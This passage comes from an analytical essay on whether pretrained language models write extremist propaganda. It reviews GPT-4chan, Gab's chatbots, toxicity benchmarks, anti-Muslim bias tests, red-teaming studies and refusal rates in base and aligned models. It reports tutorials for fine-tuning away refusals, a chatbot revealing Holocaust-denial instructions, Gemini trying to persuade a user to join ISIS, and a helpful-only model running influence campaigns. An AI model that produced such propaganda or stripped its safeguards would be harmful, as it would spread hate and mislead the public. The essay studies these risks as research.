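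They also admit that its threads lose coherence, which they attribute partly to missing images. Many conversations on /pol/ are about an image that the dataset leaves out, so the model learns from the replies without the image. GPT-4chan's training data also left out images.

### A tone of voice or a doctrine?

GPT-4chan learned to write like users of /pol/. Kilcher said the model captured the board's "offensiveness, nihilism, trolling, and deep distrust of any information whatsoever", and he warned that offensive output was very likely. Vee cites a user who typed only a greeting and got a rant about illegal immigrants.

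That describes a tone and an attitude. A doctrine has to treat some claims as true, so a writer who distrusts all information would be an unreliable propagandist for any doctrine. The board also has no single doctrine to learn. Its users are broadly hostile to the same groups, but they argue constantly about what is going on and what to do about it, and some only want to provoke a reaction. A model that imitated all of them faithfully would contradict itself from one post to the next.

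Some of the 30,000 posts must have been extremist propaganda by any reasonable definition, since the board contains plenty of it. But nobody published a count of how many posts named an enemy and justified hostile action, or how many were consistent with one another. The available evidence supports a claim about toxicity and vocabulary.

The case is also weak evidence about pretrained models in general, because Kilcher chose the texts that shaped GPT-4chan's behavior. A useful control would have been to give the same threads to GPT-J without fine-tuning and compare the replies. Kilcher was pleased that GPT-4chan could discuss events from long after its training data ended. It presumably learned of them from the thread it was answering, so GPT-J might have picked up some of the tone in the same way.

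GPT-4chan wrote like /pol/ because it was trained on posts by the board's users. It therefore can't support the conclusion, drawn by some people on the far right, that any sufficiently advanced AI becomes a white supremacist unless its makers censor it. *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Koblentz-Stenzler, 2024) reports that followers of this belief call it "Tay's Law", after a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within hours of its launch in 2016. Tay also wrote like /pol/ because the board's users had organised to feed it such material.

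### Did the copycats arrive?

In their 2020 study, McGuffie and Newhouse thought OpenAI's controls on GPT-3 were strong. But they expected extremists to succeed in weaponising copies of the model that lacked these controls, efficiently and with little experimentation.

The prediction that uncontrolled models would appear was correct. GPT-J was available within a year. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models that it offered only to selected people, and about a week later someone posted a link to the files on 4chan. *'RedPilled AI'* (Siegel, 2023), an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), describes how 4chan users turned the model into chatbots, some of which played victims of violence in ways that relied on stereotypes.

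They were also largely right about the skill required. Koblentz-Stenzler followed far-right boards and publications from April to July 2023 and found users exchanging tutorials on fine-tuning models that wouldn't refuse requests. GPT-4chan circulated widely on far-right platforms because it was easy to use.

It is much less clear that extremists used these models successfully. Koblentz-Stenzler's evidence is mostly people discussing what they would like to do. Her one sign of actual use is a mass of social media posts in which bot accounts repeated an apology for being unable to generate offensive content. Other posts in those networks contained hate speech and nationalism. The apologies show that somebody had connected bots to an aligned chatbot and hadn't checked the results. But they are evidence only of failed attempts, and a bot running on GPT-4chan or another model without alignment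 training would rarely post them.

The company Gab, which runs a social network popular with the far right, launched a chatbot service in January 2024. Gilbert reported the next month, in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*, that the service offered 91 characters, including Adolf Hitler, and that several of them questioned whether the Holocaust had happened. When asked, the default chatbot, Arya, revealed its written instructions, which included doubting the accepted history of the Holocaust and opposing vaccines.

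Unlike Kilcher's method, Gab's depends on a model that has learned to follow instructions, which GPT-J had not. A list of beliefs can specify which side the model should take, which 134.5 million forum posts can't. Gab's service may therefore be closer to ideologically coherent propaganda than GPT-4chan was, although nobody seems to have tested how consistently its chatbots follow their instructions.

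Gab has also tried to reach people beyond its own users. Blue Square Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, found Gab's chatbot, Arya, operating on X. Andrew Torba, who runs Gab, says Arya is the only model that consistently lands in the right-wing quadrant of a political quiz. The Antisemitism Research Center called Arya a "fringe tool" but said Torba's claims of growing popularity might be partly true.

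### Mostly pictures

Baele's judgement that extremists use generative AI only sporadically covers every kind of output. Of the ten early cases his chapter lists, five involve still images, three involve songs, news videos or the translation of existing statements, and only two involve models that write extremist text. Both of these are chatbots, and one is the LLaMA adaptation on 4chan.

He also gives reasons why some groups might hold back from using AI. A cleric's essay or a leader's poem is valuable because of who wrote it, and a group that gets caught faking one loses authority. Users of Islamist forums debate whether Islam permits certain AI tools. A publication that wants to impress readers intellectually gains little from extra prose of average quality. These reasons apply to text more than to pictures, since supporters are unlikely to care who drew a poster.

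Reports from 2025 and 2026 show more interest but a similar pattern. The Islamic State's Khorasan branch, which operates mainly in Afghanistan, advised supporters on AI tools in June 2025. Analysts writing for GNET take this as a sign that experimental use is becoming more organised, and they have seen Islamic State supporters ask one another about "dark" language models. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, reports in *Extremists are using AI to build propaganda* (2026) that Islamic State media have published guidelines on using AI. Such advice shows that a group wants its supporters to use AI, but not what they write with it.

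In one well-documented case involving words, a member of a pro-Islamic State chat room shared a video from a series of Arabic recitations in May 2025. GNET (2025) describes how supporters used Whisper, an OpenAI speech recognition model, to help translate this sort of material. The software helped the propaganda reach readers in another language. People had written the original, including its doctrine, so the case doesn't show whether a model can compose coherent propaganda.

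ISD's *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (2026) reports on a six-month study of low-quality AI content that celebrates jihadist violence. The researchers found 150 videos from 71 TikTok accounts, with more than 5.4 million views. The videos put attackers into dance routines, football crowds and cartoons. They contained less ideological messaging than older propaganda, and many came from people who admire mass killers of any kind. This is probably the clearest recent example of extremists using AI on a noticeable scale, but generated text played almost no part in it.

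Researchers might be missing extremist text written by language models. Generated pictures often look artificial, but specialists on extremism could barely tell a fine-tuned model's paragraphs from real ones. Private conversations are even harder to observe. ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) examines the risk that chatbots and AI companions pose in one-to-one exchanges, which would not appear in a count of public posts. The small number of known cases is therefore only modest evidence that extremists rarely use language models to write.

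The volume of material is easier to observe. If extremists were using these models to produce propaganda in bulk on public platforms, researchers should see much more of it, even without knowing which items a machine had written. Another analysis for GNET found little evidence of a significant surge, or of extremists reaching new groups of people more effectively. However, a December 2025 GNET article states in passing that extremists use AI for propaganda on an "ever-growing scale". That may be true of images, at least.

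Writing may not have held propagandists back, since a short forum post takes little effort to write and anyone can copy an old one. Reaching readers with thousands of posts also requires accounts that moderators don't remove. Kilcher made this point in his own defence, saying that most websites require a login and that even 4chan, which doesn't, had eventually blocked him.

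## Do pretrained models produce extremist text when nobody asks for it?

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers supplied extremist text, either as training data or in the prompt. The main exception is a set of plain questions McGuffie and Newhouse asked GPT-3, which answered most of them neutrally. But a handful of questions can't reveal a rare behavior, and researchers can't carefully read the thousands of outputs that might reveal it. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) instead used software to score the outputs for toxicity.

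They tested GPT-1 (OpenAI's first GPT model, trained on books), the smallest GPT-2, the largest GPT-3, and CTRL, whose users choose a type of text by putting a code at the start. They ran CTRL with its code for web pages and again with its code for Wikipedia, and counted these as two models. They analysed GPT-3's output without OpenAI's content filter, according to the Allen Institute for AI, where several of the researchers worked. Each output was at most 20 tokens, or about 15 words.

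The scores came from Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. It estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The researchers counted a text as toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

### How many tries?

In the first test the models received no prompt, only the token that marks the start of a text. Each model wrote 10,000 outputs, from which the researchers repeatedly drew random batches. They used two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the average score of the worst output in a batch of *k*:

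$$\text{expected maximum toxicity}=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le i\le k}\text{score}(x_i)\right]$$

Toxicity probability is the chance that a batch contains at least one toxic output. If each output is toxic with probability *p*, independently of the others, it equals

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs are toxic. A batch of 25 then has about a 22% chance of containing at least one toxic output (1 − 0.99²⁵), and a batch of 1,000 has a 99.996% chance. The model is therefore almost never toxic in a single output but almost certain to produce toxic text in a large batch.

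Without a prompt, GPT-2 had a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic output in 25, which implies a rate of about 1.6%, or one toxic output in 63. At that rate, the chance rises to about 80% for 100 outputs. Expected maximum toxicity also rises with the number of outputs. GPT-2's was 0.44 for 25 outputs and 0.65 for 100. All five models passed 0.5 within 100 outputs, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000.

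A claim that a model "readily" produces some kind of text therefore needs a rate and a number of tries. GPT-2 took about 0.2 seconds per output on the researchers' hardware, so at a rate of 1.6%, a person who wanted one toxic sentence from it would wait only about 13 seconds on average. The same rate would be too high for a company building the model into an email program. *GLaM* (2021), Google's paper on one of its large models, calls even one toxic suggestion in 100 very problematic for applications.

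### Half-sentences from the web

For the second test, the researchers collected 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They cut every sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. Each model continued each prompt 25 times.

| Model | Non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic output in 25 | Toxic prompts with at least one toxic output in 25 |
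|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, web code | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia code | 44% | 82% |

GPT-3's figure could be 50% even if far fewer than half its continuations of harmless prompts were toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, a rate of 2.7% per output would produce that figure. Prompts differ, though, and if half of them led to toxic text 20% of the time and the other half never did, the figure would still be 50% but the average rate would be 10%. The true average must be at least 2.7%, but there isn't enough information in the table to narrow it down much further.

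More than a third of the 77,000 non-toxic prompts must be the openings of sentences that turn toxic later, because half the original sentences were toxic as a whole but only about 22,000 of the prompts cut from them were. Gehman and colleagues looked at the prompts that made all five models write highly toxic text and found that the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or to stop partway through a common phrase whose next word is often vulgar. A model that predicts well will often supply that word. *GLaM* likewise attributes the fairly high toxicity of the human continuations of mild prompts to the way the researchers sampled the sentences. The rates in the table are probably well above what ordinary prompts would produce.

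The Wikipedia version of CTRL wrote much less toxic text than the other models without a prompt, but came close to them with one. Gehman and colleagues found this surprising because it "was trained on just Wikipedia", but according to their own description of the models, CTRL also learned from web pages and books. The Wikipedia code only indicates what kind of text should follow. Half a sentence from an angry web page could easily outweigh that code, because it is strong evidence that the text doesn't come from an encyclopedia.

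A later experiment fits this explanation. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) sampled 4,096 texts from pretrained models, first with only a start token and then with Wikipedia's web address in front. Adding the address lowered average toxicity, even for a model trained on documents without addresses, though the effect was larger for a model trained on documents labelled with them. An "unprompted" rate therefore still depends on what the model infers about the source of the text, and a start token alone gives it almost no information about that source.

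### What the classifier gets wrong

Three of the researchers checked Perspective by hand. They agreed with it on 88% of 100 human-written documents but on only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2, so Perspective seems less reliable on the kind of text the experiment measured.

Perspective's errors also follow a pattern. Gehman and colleagues cite earlier findings that such classifiers overestimate the toxicity of texts that mention a minority, such as a man's statement that he is gay, and of texts in African American English. In their own data, Perspective's scores rose with the likelihood that a text was in that dialect. Classifiers also rely heavily on swearwords. But when the researchers blocked GPT-2 from writing any word on a long list of profanities and slurs, its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell only from 48% to 43%, so Perspective must have been responding to more than the words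 on that list.

False alarms matter most when the true rate is low. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless text in 100, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 22% in 25 tries. Part of GPT-2's 1.6% could be false alarms, but the paper's examples show that some of it is real.

*TriEval* (2026), which proposes using a language model as the judge instead, adds that Perspective can change between versions. The same texts may get different scores a few years later, so comparing a 2020 figure with a recent one is risky.

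For a study of propaganda, misses are a bigger problem than false alarms, since an experiment like this might count courteous propaganda as harmless.

### Violent stories about Muslims

A model with a low average rate can still do much worse on particular subjects. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3 complete a sentence beginning "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. They then counted the completions that contained a word from a list of terms for violence.

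They found such words in 66 completions. The weapons and settings varied, so GPT-3 wasn't repeating a few memorised headlines. Such words were far less common when they replaced the Muslims with members of other religions. Christians had the next highest rate, at around 15%, according to a follow-up study, *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022). In another test, GPT-3 had to complete an analogy ending in "Muslim is to", and its answer was "terrorist" or a related word 23% of the time. The most troubling answer for Jews was "money", at 5%.

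The word list is crude. It includes "shot" and allows partial matches, so a completion in the paper's appendix about two Muslims ordering shots of vodka would count as violent. The list also doesn't separate attackers from victims. When Abid and colleagues extended the opening to say that the two Muslims were going to a mosque to worship peacefully, the completions were still consistently violent, but some may have described an attack on the worshippers, as many real news reports about mosques do.

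These flaws can't explain the difference between the groups. Jokes about ordering drinks would produce false matches for Christians too. Chance can't explain it either, because with 100 completions per group, the 95% confidence intervals are about 56–75% for Muslims and about 9–23% for Christians.

The researchers then put a short sentence with a positive adjective about Muslims before the opening. Across 50 adjectives, the share of violent completions fell from 66% to an average of 46%. They generated 120 new completions using the six most effective adjectives, and 20% were violent. Because these completions were new, the improvement wasn't just the result of picking adjectives that had done well by chance. Abid and colleagues note that 20% is still above the rate for Christians, but the samples are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

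"Hard-working" and "luxurious" were among the best adjectives because they changed the subject. "Calm", an opposite of "violent", made no significant difference. After "luxurious", many completions were about money and expensive meals, including one in which the two Muslims robbed a bank. The added sentence seems to have given GPT-3 a different story to continue, and there is no reason to think it weakened the association itself.

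Alignment training reduced violent completions, but not reliably. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, repeated the test on InstructGPT and found few violent completions and only a weak bias. When they replaced the word "Muslims" with common Muslim names, the rate of violent completions rose several-fold. They found a much stronger bias in the 2023 version of ChatGPT, regardless of how they worded the prompt.

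### Insults and violence without a cause

In this test, the original GPT-3 wrote violent completions 66% of the time. But neither this result nor the toxicity rates show a model producing extremist propaganda.

Most of the toxic outputs that Gehman and colleagues print are sexual remarks or abuse between characters in a scene, not attempts to win support for a cause. A limit of 20 tokens per output left the models little room to name an enemy, make an accusation and demand action.

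A story about two Muslims attacking a bar is closer to propaganda, because it repeats a stereotype that anti-Muslim movements depend on. But it contains no political programme and addresses no audience. The same sentences could appear in a thriller or a news report, and a news report about a terrorist attack doesn't justify hostility towards a whole religion. A propagandist could post the story as real news, but would then be the one supplying the cause and choosing the readers.

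The two experiments are better evidence about what a model could draw on to write propaganda. GPT-3 strongly associated Muslims with violence without being shown examples first. This might make it easier to get propaganda from GPT-3 against Muslims than against groups it doesn't associate with violence. Abid and colleagues didn't test that, and in the QAnon study, examples changed GPT-3's answers on a subject where its default answers had been sober.

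### Newer pretrained models

Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared several open-weight models released between 2022 and 2024, again using Perspective. For two of them, they tested both the pretrained model and a version with alignment training:

| Model | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 20.3% | 98.8% |
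| Llama 3.1 8B, aligned | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, aligned | 4.7% | 79.3% |

These percentages are probably the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic output. The paper describes them as average toxicity scores, but it reports an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84 for the pretrained Llama on toxic prompts, and an average can't be higher than the maximum. If they are shares of prompts, the proportion of toxic outputs depends heavily on how many outputs were generated per prompt. Llama's 20.3% could mean that about a fifth of its outputs were toxic if there was one output per prompt, or as few as 0.9% if there were 25.

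For the same reason, the drop from GPT-3's 50% to Llama's 20% isn't evidence that pretrained models have become less toxic. The prompts also differ, and Perspective may have changed. Comparing each pretrained model with its aligned version is much more reliable. Alignment training cut the figure for harmless prompts by a factor of about eight for Llama and five for Mistral, but reduced it far less for toxic prompts. The pretrained models continued a toxic opening with more toxic text almost every time, much as the 2020 models did.

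Developers now mostly report toxicity for the aligned versions. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open models from Switzerland, gives results for 20 models on a tenth of the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. All 20 had received further training after pretraining, and their scores range from 0.0 to 4.2. The scores come from a different classifier than the standard benchmark uses, and the report warns against comparing them with the benchmark's results. The safety tables in *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, likewise cover the models that follow instructions and those that reason before answering. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication of the earlier work, still uses GPT-2, partly because it takes little compute to run. The pretrained models that people can download today have received less of this kind of testing than GPT-2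 has.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pretrained version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights helps with harmful requests, not whether it produces extremist text unprompted. They collected one response to each request from two benchmarks and had another language model judge whether it gave substantial help. The pretrained model's responses did so for 39.0% of the requests in one benchmark and 35.4% in the other, compared with 3.9% and 9.8% for the final version trained to follow instructions.

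These figures describe what the model does when somebody asks, so they can't be compared with toxicity rates for harmless prompts. They are also a poor measure of willingness, because a pretrained model that continues a request with more requests neither helps nor refuses. The rate on the first benchmark rose to 55.7% in a version made by applying reinforcement learning on general tasks directly to the pretrained model. That version may have been better at answering questions rather than more willing to help, although Latif and colleagues caution that the versions differ in their training data and objectives.

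None of these measurements counts extremist propaganda separately from toxic or otherwise harmful text. Measuring its rate would require longer outputs and specialists to read them. If the specialists read 3,000 outputs and found no propaganda, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 0.1%. At that rate, a service that generated a million texts a day could be producing a thousand pieces of propaganda daily.

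## Do more capable pretrained models produce it more readily or less?

McGuffie and Newhouse reported in 2020 that GPT-3 showed a "significant improvement" over GPT-2 in generating extremist texts. If greater capability caused that improvement, the problem might grow with every new generation of models, but the comparison can't isolate capability. When the researchers moved to the much larger model, they also switched from fine-tuning to prompting and changed the tasks. They had GPT-2 continue a single sentence, while they had GPT-3 answer questions, extend forum threads and write comments in Russian. Manifestos are the only type of text that appears in both studies, and the 2020 paper prints just three from GPT-3, one of which may not be the model's own work.

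These differences don't all favour GPT-3. Fine-tuning on whole manifestos should have helped GPT-2 with vocabulary and tone, but GPT-2 had to write its longer texts as a chain of separate pieces, which made it harder to keep an argument together. It's impossible to tell from the two papers how much of the improvement came from the larger model.

### Writing it better and writing it more often

Capability could have two separate effects. A more capable model may write better propaganda when the prompt calls for it, and it may also be more or less likely to write propaganda at all. Let *a* be the probability that a model responds to a prompt by attempting propaganda, and *q* the probability that an attempt is coherent enough to use. Then

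$$p(\text{usable propaganda})=a\times q$$

Suppose a small model attempts propaganda 60% of the time and 10% of its attempts are usable, so it produces usable propaganda 6% of the time. A larger model that attempts it 30% of the time, with 60% of its attempts usable, produces usable propaganda 18% of the time. A researcher who counted only refusals would call the larger model safer, even though it produces usable propaganda three times as often.

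CTEC's two studies are mostly evidence about *q*, because the researchers chose training texts and prompts that called for extremist writing, then judged how good the result was.

There is some reason to expect more capable models to produce extremist propaganda more readily after some prompts and less readily after others. A better predictor should come closer to what a person would have written next, so it should be more likely to continue a manifesto in kind and less likely to drift from a recipe into politics. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, found that few-shot performance rose faster with model size than zero-shot performance, which suggests that larger models follow examples more closely. Toxicity rates don't show the same pattern, however. The largest GPT-3 is about 1,400 times larger than the smallest GPT-2, but the two models had nearly equal rates after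 harmless prompts and also after toxic ones.

### Nearly 39,000 attacks on twelve models

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, compared model sizes much more cleanly. The researchers, from the AI company Anthropic, built models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights and turned each into four kinds of chatbot. They then paid 324 American crowdworkers to "red team" the chatbots, or try to make them misbehave. The crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts, called attacks, without knowing which chatbot they were talking to.

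One of the four kinds of model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train InstructGPT. Ganguli and colleagues call the reward model, which learns from people's judgements, a preference model.

| Kind of chatbot | How it worked | Attacks | Change with size, by harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The prompt contained one example conversation | 5,152 | Flat |
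| Prompted | It imitated 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation | 21,957 | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | It wrote 16 answers, and the attacker saw the two that the preference model rated least harmful | 3,981 | Flat |
| RLHF | Further training rewarded answers that the preference model rated highly | 7,871 | Harder to attack as size increased |

The plain chatbots, which are the closest to ordinary pretrained models, showed no clear change in vulnerability across a nearly twentyfold range of sizes. This surprised the researchers because larger models had typically produced more toxic responses in their earlier work. One possible explanation is that a fixed prompt may suit one model better than another, while a human attacker whose first approach fails can try something else.

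The RLHF result needs more careful interpretation because the harmlessness score came from the same preference model that had trained the RLHF chatbots, so they were in effect scored on what they had been trained to optimize. The researchers also matched the sizes of the two models, training a 52-billion-weight chatbot with a 52-billion-weight preference model and a 2.7-billion-weight chatbot with a 2.7-billion-weight one. Some of the improvement with size could therefore be due to better training from the larger preference models.

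The attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation, and these ratings don't confirm the trend. They showed no clear change with model size for any kind of chatbot, including RLHF models. But the ratings were noisy: when three other people reviewed a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with one another and the attacker was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Such noise makes differences between models look smaller. If raters misjudged one conversation in five at random, for example, a true gap of ten percentage points would look like a gap of six.

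Roughly 80% of the attacks also came from only about 50 of the crowdworkers. Ganguli and colleagues reanalysed the data to account for this and for differences in the attackers' skill, and their main results did not change much.

Their experiment measures tendency (*a*) when somebody is trying hard to raise it, and provides little evidence about the quality of the writing. It also isn't a test of extremist propaganda. Reviewers labelled the subject of each conversation in a sample, and "terrorism & organized crime" was one of the less common labels. The sample came entirely from the largest prompted and RLHF chatbots, so there is no such breakdown for the plain models. The flat trend may not continue in the leading systems of 2026, which are far more capable than a 2022 model with 52 billion weights.

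### Some pretrained models refuse

The plain chatbots were given an example conversation with an assistant before the attacks began. Later work suggests that this framing matters a great deal, because a pretrained model will sometimes refuse harmful requests when it writes an assistant's lines.

*Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of three pretrained models on 100 harmful requests laid out as dialogues. On average the models refused 48% of the requests, compared with 90% for versions with alignment training. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so they weren't refusing everything.

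One of the three was LLaMA 1, which Meta had trained on text from before the release of ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the requests, so imitation of ChatGPT can't fully explain the refusals. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some were "incompetent refusals", in which the model claimed that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out.

Refusals caused by incompetence complicate any comparison between weak and strong models. A more capable model should have less reason to claim that it doesn't understand a request, so its refusal rate could fall even if it were no more willing to help. It could also recognise more harmful requests as ones an assistant would decline, which would raise the rate. It isn't possible to tell from the overall refusal rate alone which of these has happened.

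*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals in three other pretrained models using a different set of harmful requests. A co-author of the LessWrong post also reported in a comment under it that they had tried Pythia, an older model with public training data.

| Pretrained model | Weights | Harmful requests refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 12 billion | 13% | Comment on *Base LLMs refuse too* |
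| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 16% | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 35% | Yu and colleagues |
| LLaMA 1 | 7 billion | About half | *Base LLMs refuse too* |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 48% | Yu and colleagues |

The largest model refused least often, but it is one of the oldest and least capable, and its answers were often nonsense. Llama 3 is much more capable than Pythia despite having fewer weights. The table shows no simple effect of size. It also can't isolate an effect of capability, because the developers used different training data and the researchers used different requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports an even wider range, from 29.5% to 97.5%, among pretrained models from three families, and higher rates after alignment training.

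In the post's Pythia test, putting a short description of a helpful and polite assistant before the requests raised refusals from 13% to 100% without any change to the weights. That difference was larger than the one between any two models in the table. A reader of the post suggested that a pretrained model would predict far fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an assistant. A refusal rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. Since examples in a prompt can also change a pretrained model's answers, a high rate doesn't rule out misuse.

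These models refuse harmful requests in general, but their refusal rate for propaganda requests might be higher or lower. Many people who want propaganda from a pretrained model also wouldn't phrase it as a request to an assistant.

### Before and after alignment training

Researchers can avoid that last problem by giving the model the beginning of a harmful text instead of a request. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) turned existing collections of harmful requests into unfinished texts. Their ordinary pretrained model, with 1.7 billion weights, produced harmful continuations 44% of the time. They report a rate near zero after alignment training.

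However, the two figures come from different tests. The pretrained model completed texts, while the aligned one answered requests from four standard benchmarks. Some of the fall may be due to this change in format, because a partly written text influences a model's output more strongly than a question does.

"Near zero" also seems too low. When Maini and colleagues later trained the aligned model further on school mathematics, which contained nothing harmful, its rate of harmful answers nearly quadrupled. Elsewhere they give the resulting rate as 38.8%, which implies a starting rate of around 10%. The model's ability to write harmful text must have survived alignment training, because a few maths problems can't have taught it that. In the terms used above, alignment training had lowered *a* and left *q* more or less intact.

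The 44% isn't typical of pretrained models either. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) used the same collection of unfinished texts and reported 9.89% for its own ordinary pretrained model. The models came from different teams, which may have judged harm differently, but the gap is too wide to treat either number as the rate for pretrained models.

Alignment training varies in strength. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that the official aligned version of one Mistral model complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. The developer hasn't published how it trained that version, so outsiders can't tell whether it barely addressed refusals or tried to teach them and failed. Comparing a pretrained model with its official aligned version measures the effect of one company's training, and the result may not apply to another company's models.

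Differences in alignment training also make it hard to see any effect of size among aligned models. *SafeTune* (2026) tested four small models of similar size, with 0.8 to 1.5 billion weights, on prompts that invited harmful answers. The share of harmful responses ranged from 5.8% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 to 74.5% for Qwen 3.5.

In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), the largest of five open-weight models complied with harmful requests least often and the smallest most often. This is consistent with larger models being safer, but a random ranking would put the largest and smallest in those places one time in 20. The models also differed in training data and alignment methods, and the study does not attribute the ranking to size.

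*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) separates the two effects more cleanly. It found that hazardous knowledge rose with size in the Llama 3 family, while compliance with dangerous requests depended mostly on whether the models still had their safeguards. That result concerns biology. Knowledge of an extremist doctrine probably also improves with size, but writing propaganda also requires style and a consistent argument, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

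### Propaganda tests on aligned models

Several recent studies test extremist or propagandistic writing directly, but on models that have had alignment training. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o, an aligned version of Llama 3.1, and Mistral Small 3 to write propaganda articles from the theses of 1,000 news articles. It did not include a pretrained version of any of these models, so it can't show whether alignment training made propaganda more or less likely.

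*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduced a test of whether models will try to persuade someone of harmful things, regardless of success. It is one of the few measures of tendency that cover extremism. In one conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade a user to join ISIS.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) followed this up with newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had improved and now almost never complied on extreme topics, including radicalisation. However, Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade, without tricks to get around its safeguards, and the researchers judged that Gemini had become worse.

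All three companies' models had become more capable in the meantime, but how readily they produced this material changed in opposite directions. Capability alone can't explain that. The most likely explanation is a difference in alignment training or other safeguards, although the companies' pretraining data may differ too. The results would look the same whether the underlying pretrained models were equally ready to write recruitment material for ISIS or very different.

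### Why outsiders can't test the strongest pretrained models

Outsiders could settle this by testing the pretrained versions of the strongest systems, but developers rarely release them. Anthropic, for example, describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as a model that it pretrained and then processed further, and customers get only the finished product. Most of the pretrained versions that companies publish are of open-weight models, so nearly all the comparisons above involve Llama, Mistral or Qwen.

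Developers sometimes test a "helpful-only" version of a model themselves, one trained to follow instructions but with little or no training to refuse harmful ones. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes such a test from Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. A helpful-only version with reduced harmlessness training tried to run influence campaigns on a simulated social media platform with moderators and opponents. One of the two scenarios was a campaign to discourage people from voting.

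Such a test can show what a model is able to do once refusals are mostly out of the way, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would have written straight after pretraining. A helpful-only model complies at a high rate partly because it has been trained to answer requests. It will write the leaflet where a pretrained model might continue with a list of other leaflets to write. Running a campaign also takes planning and tool use, and a model could do both well with posts that contain no extremist doctrine.

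A helpful-only model may still refuse some requests. A reader of *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that if models learn some refusals in pretraining, leaving out safety training won't remove them. Tests of helpful-only models could therefore underestimate what a determined person could get from the same model.

Outside researchers can only approximate these helpful-only versions. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) did so by fine-tuning aligned open-weight models until they refused far less often. The models' scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry stayed about the same, which again suggests that refusals and knowledge can vary separately. But the resulting models have been through pretraining, alignment training and further training to undo part of the alignment, so they resemble a pretrained model even less than a developer's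 own helpful-only version does.

A less restricted product is not the same as a pretrained model. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, covers two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, which Anthropic makes available only to some users, has the relevant safeguards lifted, but the alignment training remains in its weights.

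Companies that study people working with less restricted models haven't prioritized propaganda. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) checked seven companies for trials that test whether a model helps people do something dangerous. It listed only one, in which Anthropic gave participants a version of Claude without safeguards and asked them to plan how to acquire a biological weapon.

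Researchers could still learn a good deal by comparing pretrained models that anyone can download. They could give the same neutral and slanted openings to several sizes of model from one family, all trained on the same data. Specialists would record separately whether each output was an attempt at propaganda and, if so, whether it was coherent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attempt rates of 10% and 15%, the researchers would need about 700 outputs from each model.

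## How far does the training data decide what the model will write?

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) points out that a model pretrained on toxic documents learns some of the structure of toxic language. Developers might therefore hope to prevent a model from writing propaganda by deleting propaganda from its training data. Some researchers report that deletion removes certain harmful abilities, while others argue that a model trained without any harmful text is worse at recognising and rejecting it. Several teams have tested these ideas by training models on altered data, but they studied toxicity, harmful requests or technical knowledge, not extremist propaganda.

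### How extremist text gets in

The same paragraph of a manifesto may appear on a forum, in a newspaper report, in a scholar's analysis and in a blogger's rebuttal, and software that collects web pages picks up all four copies.

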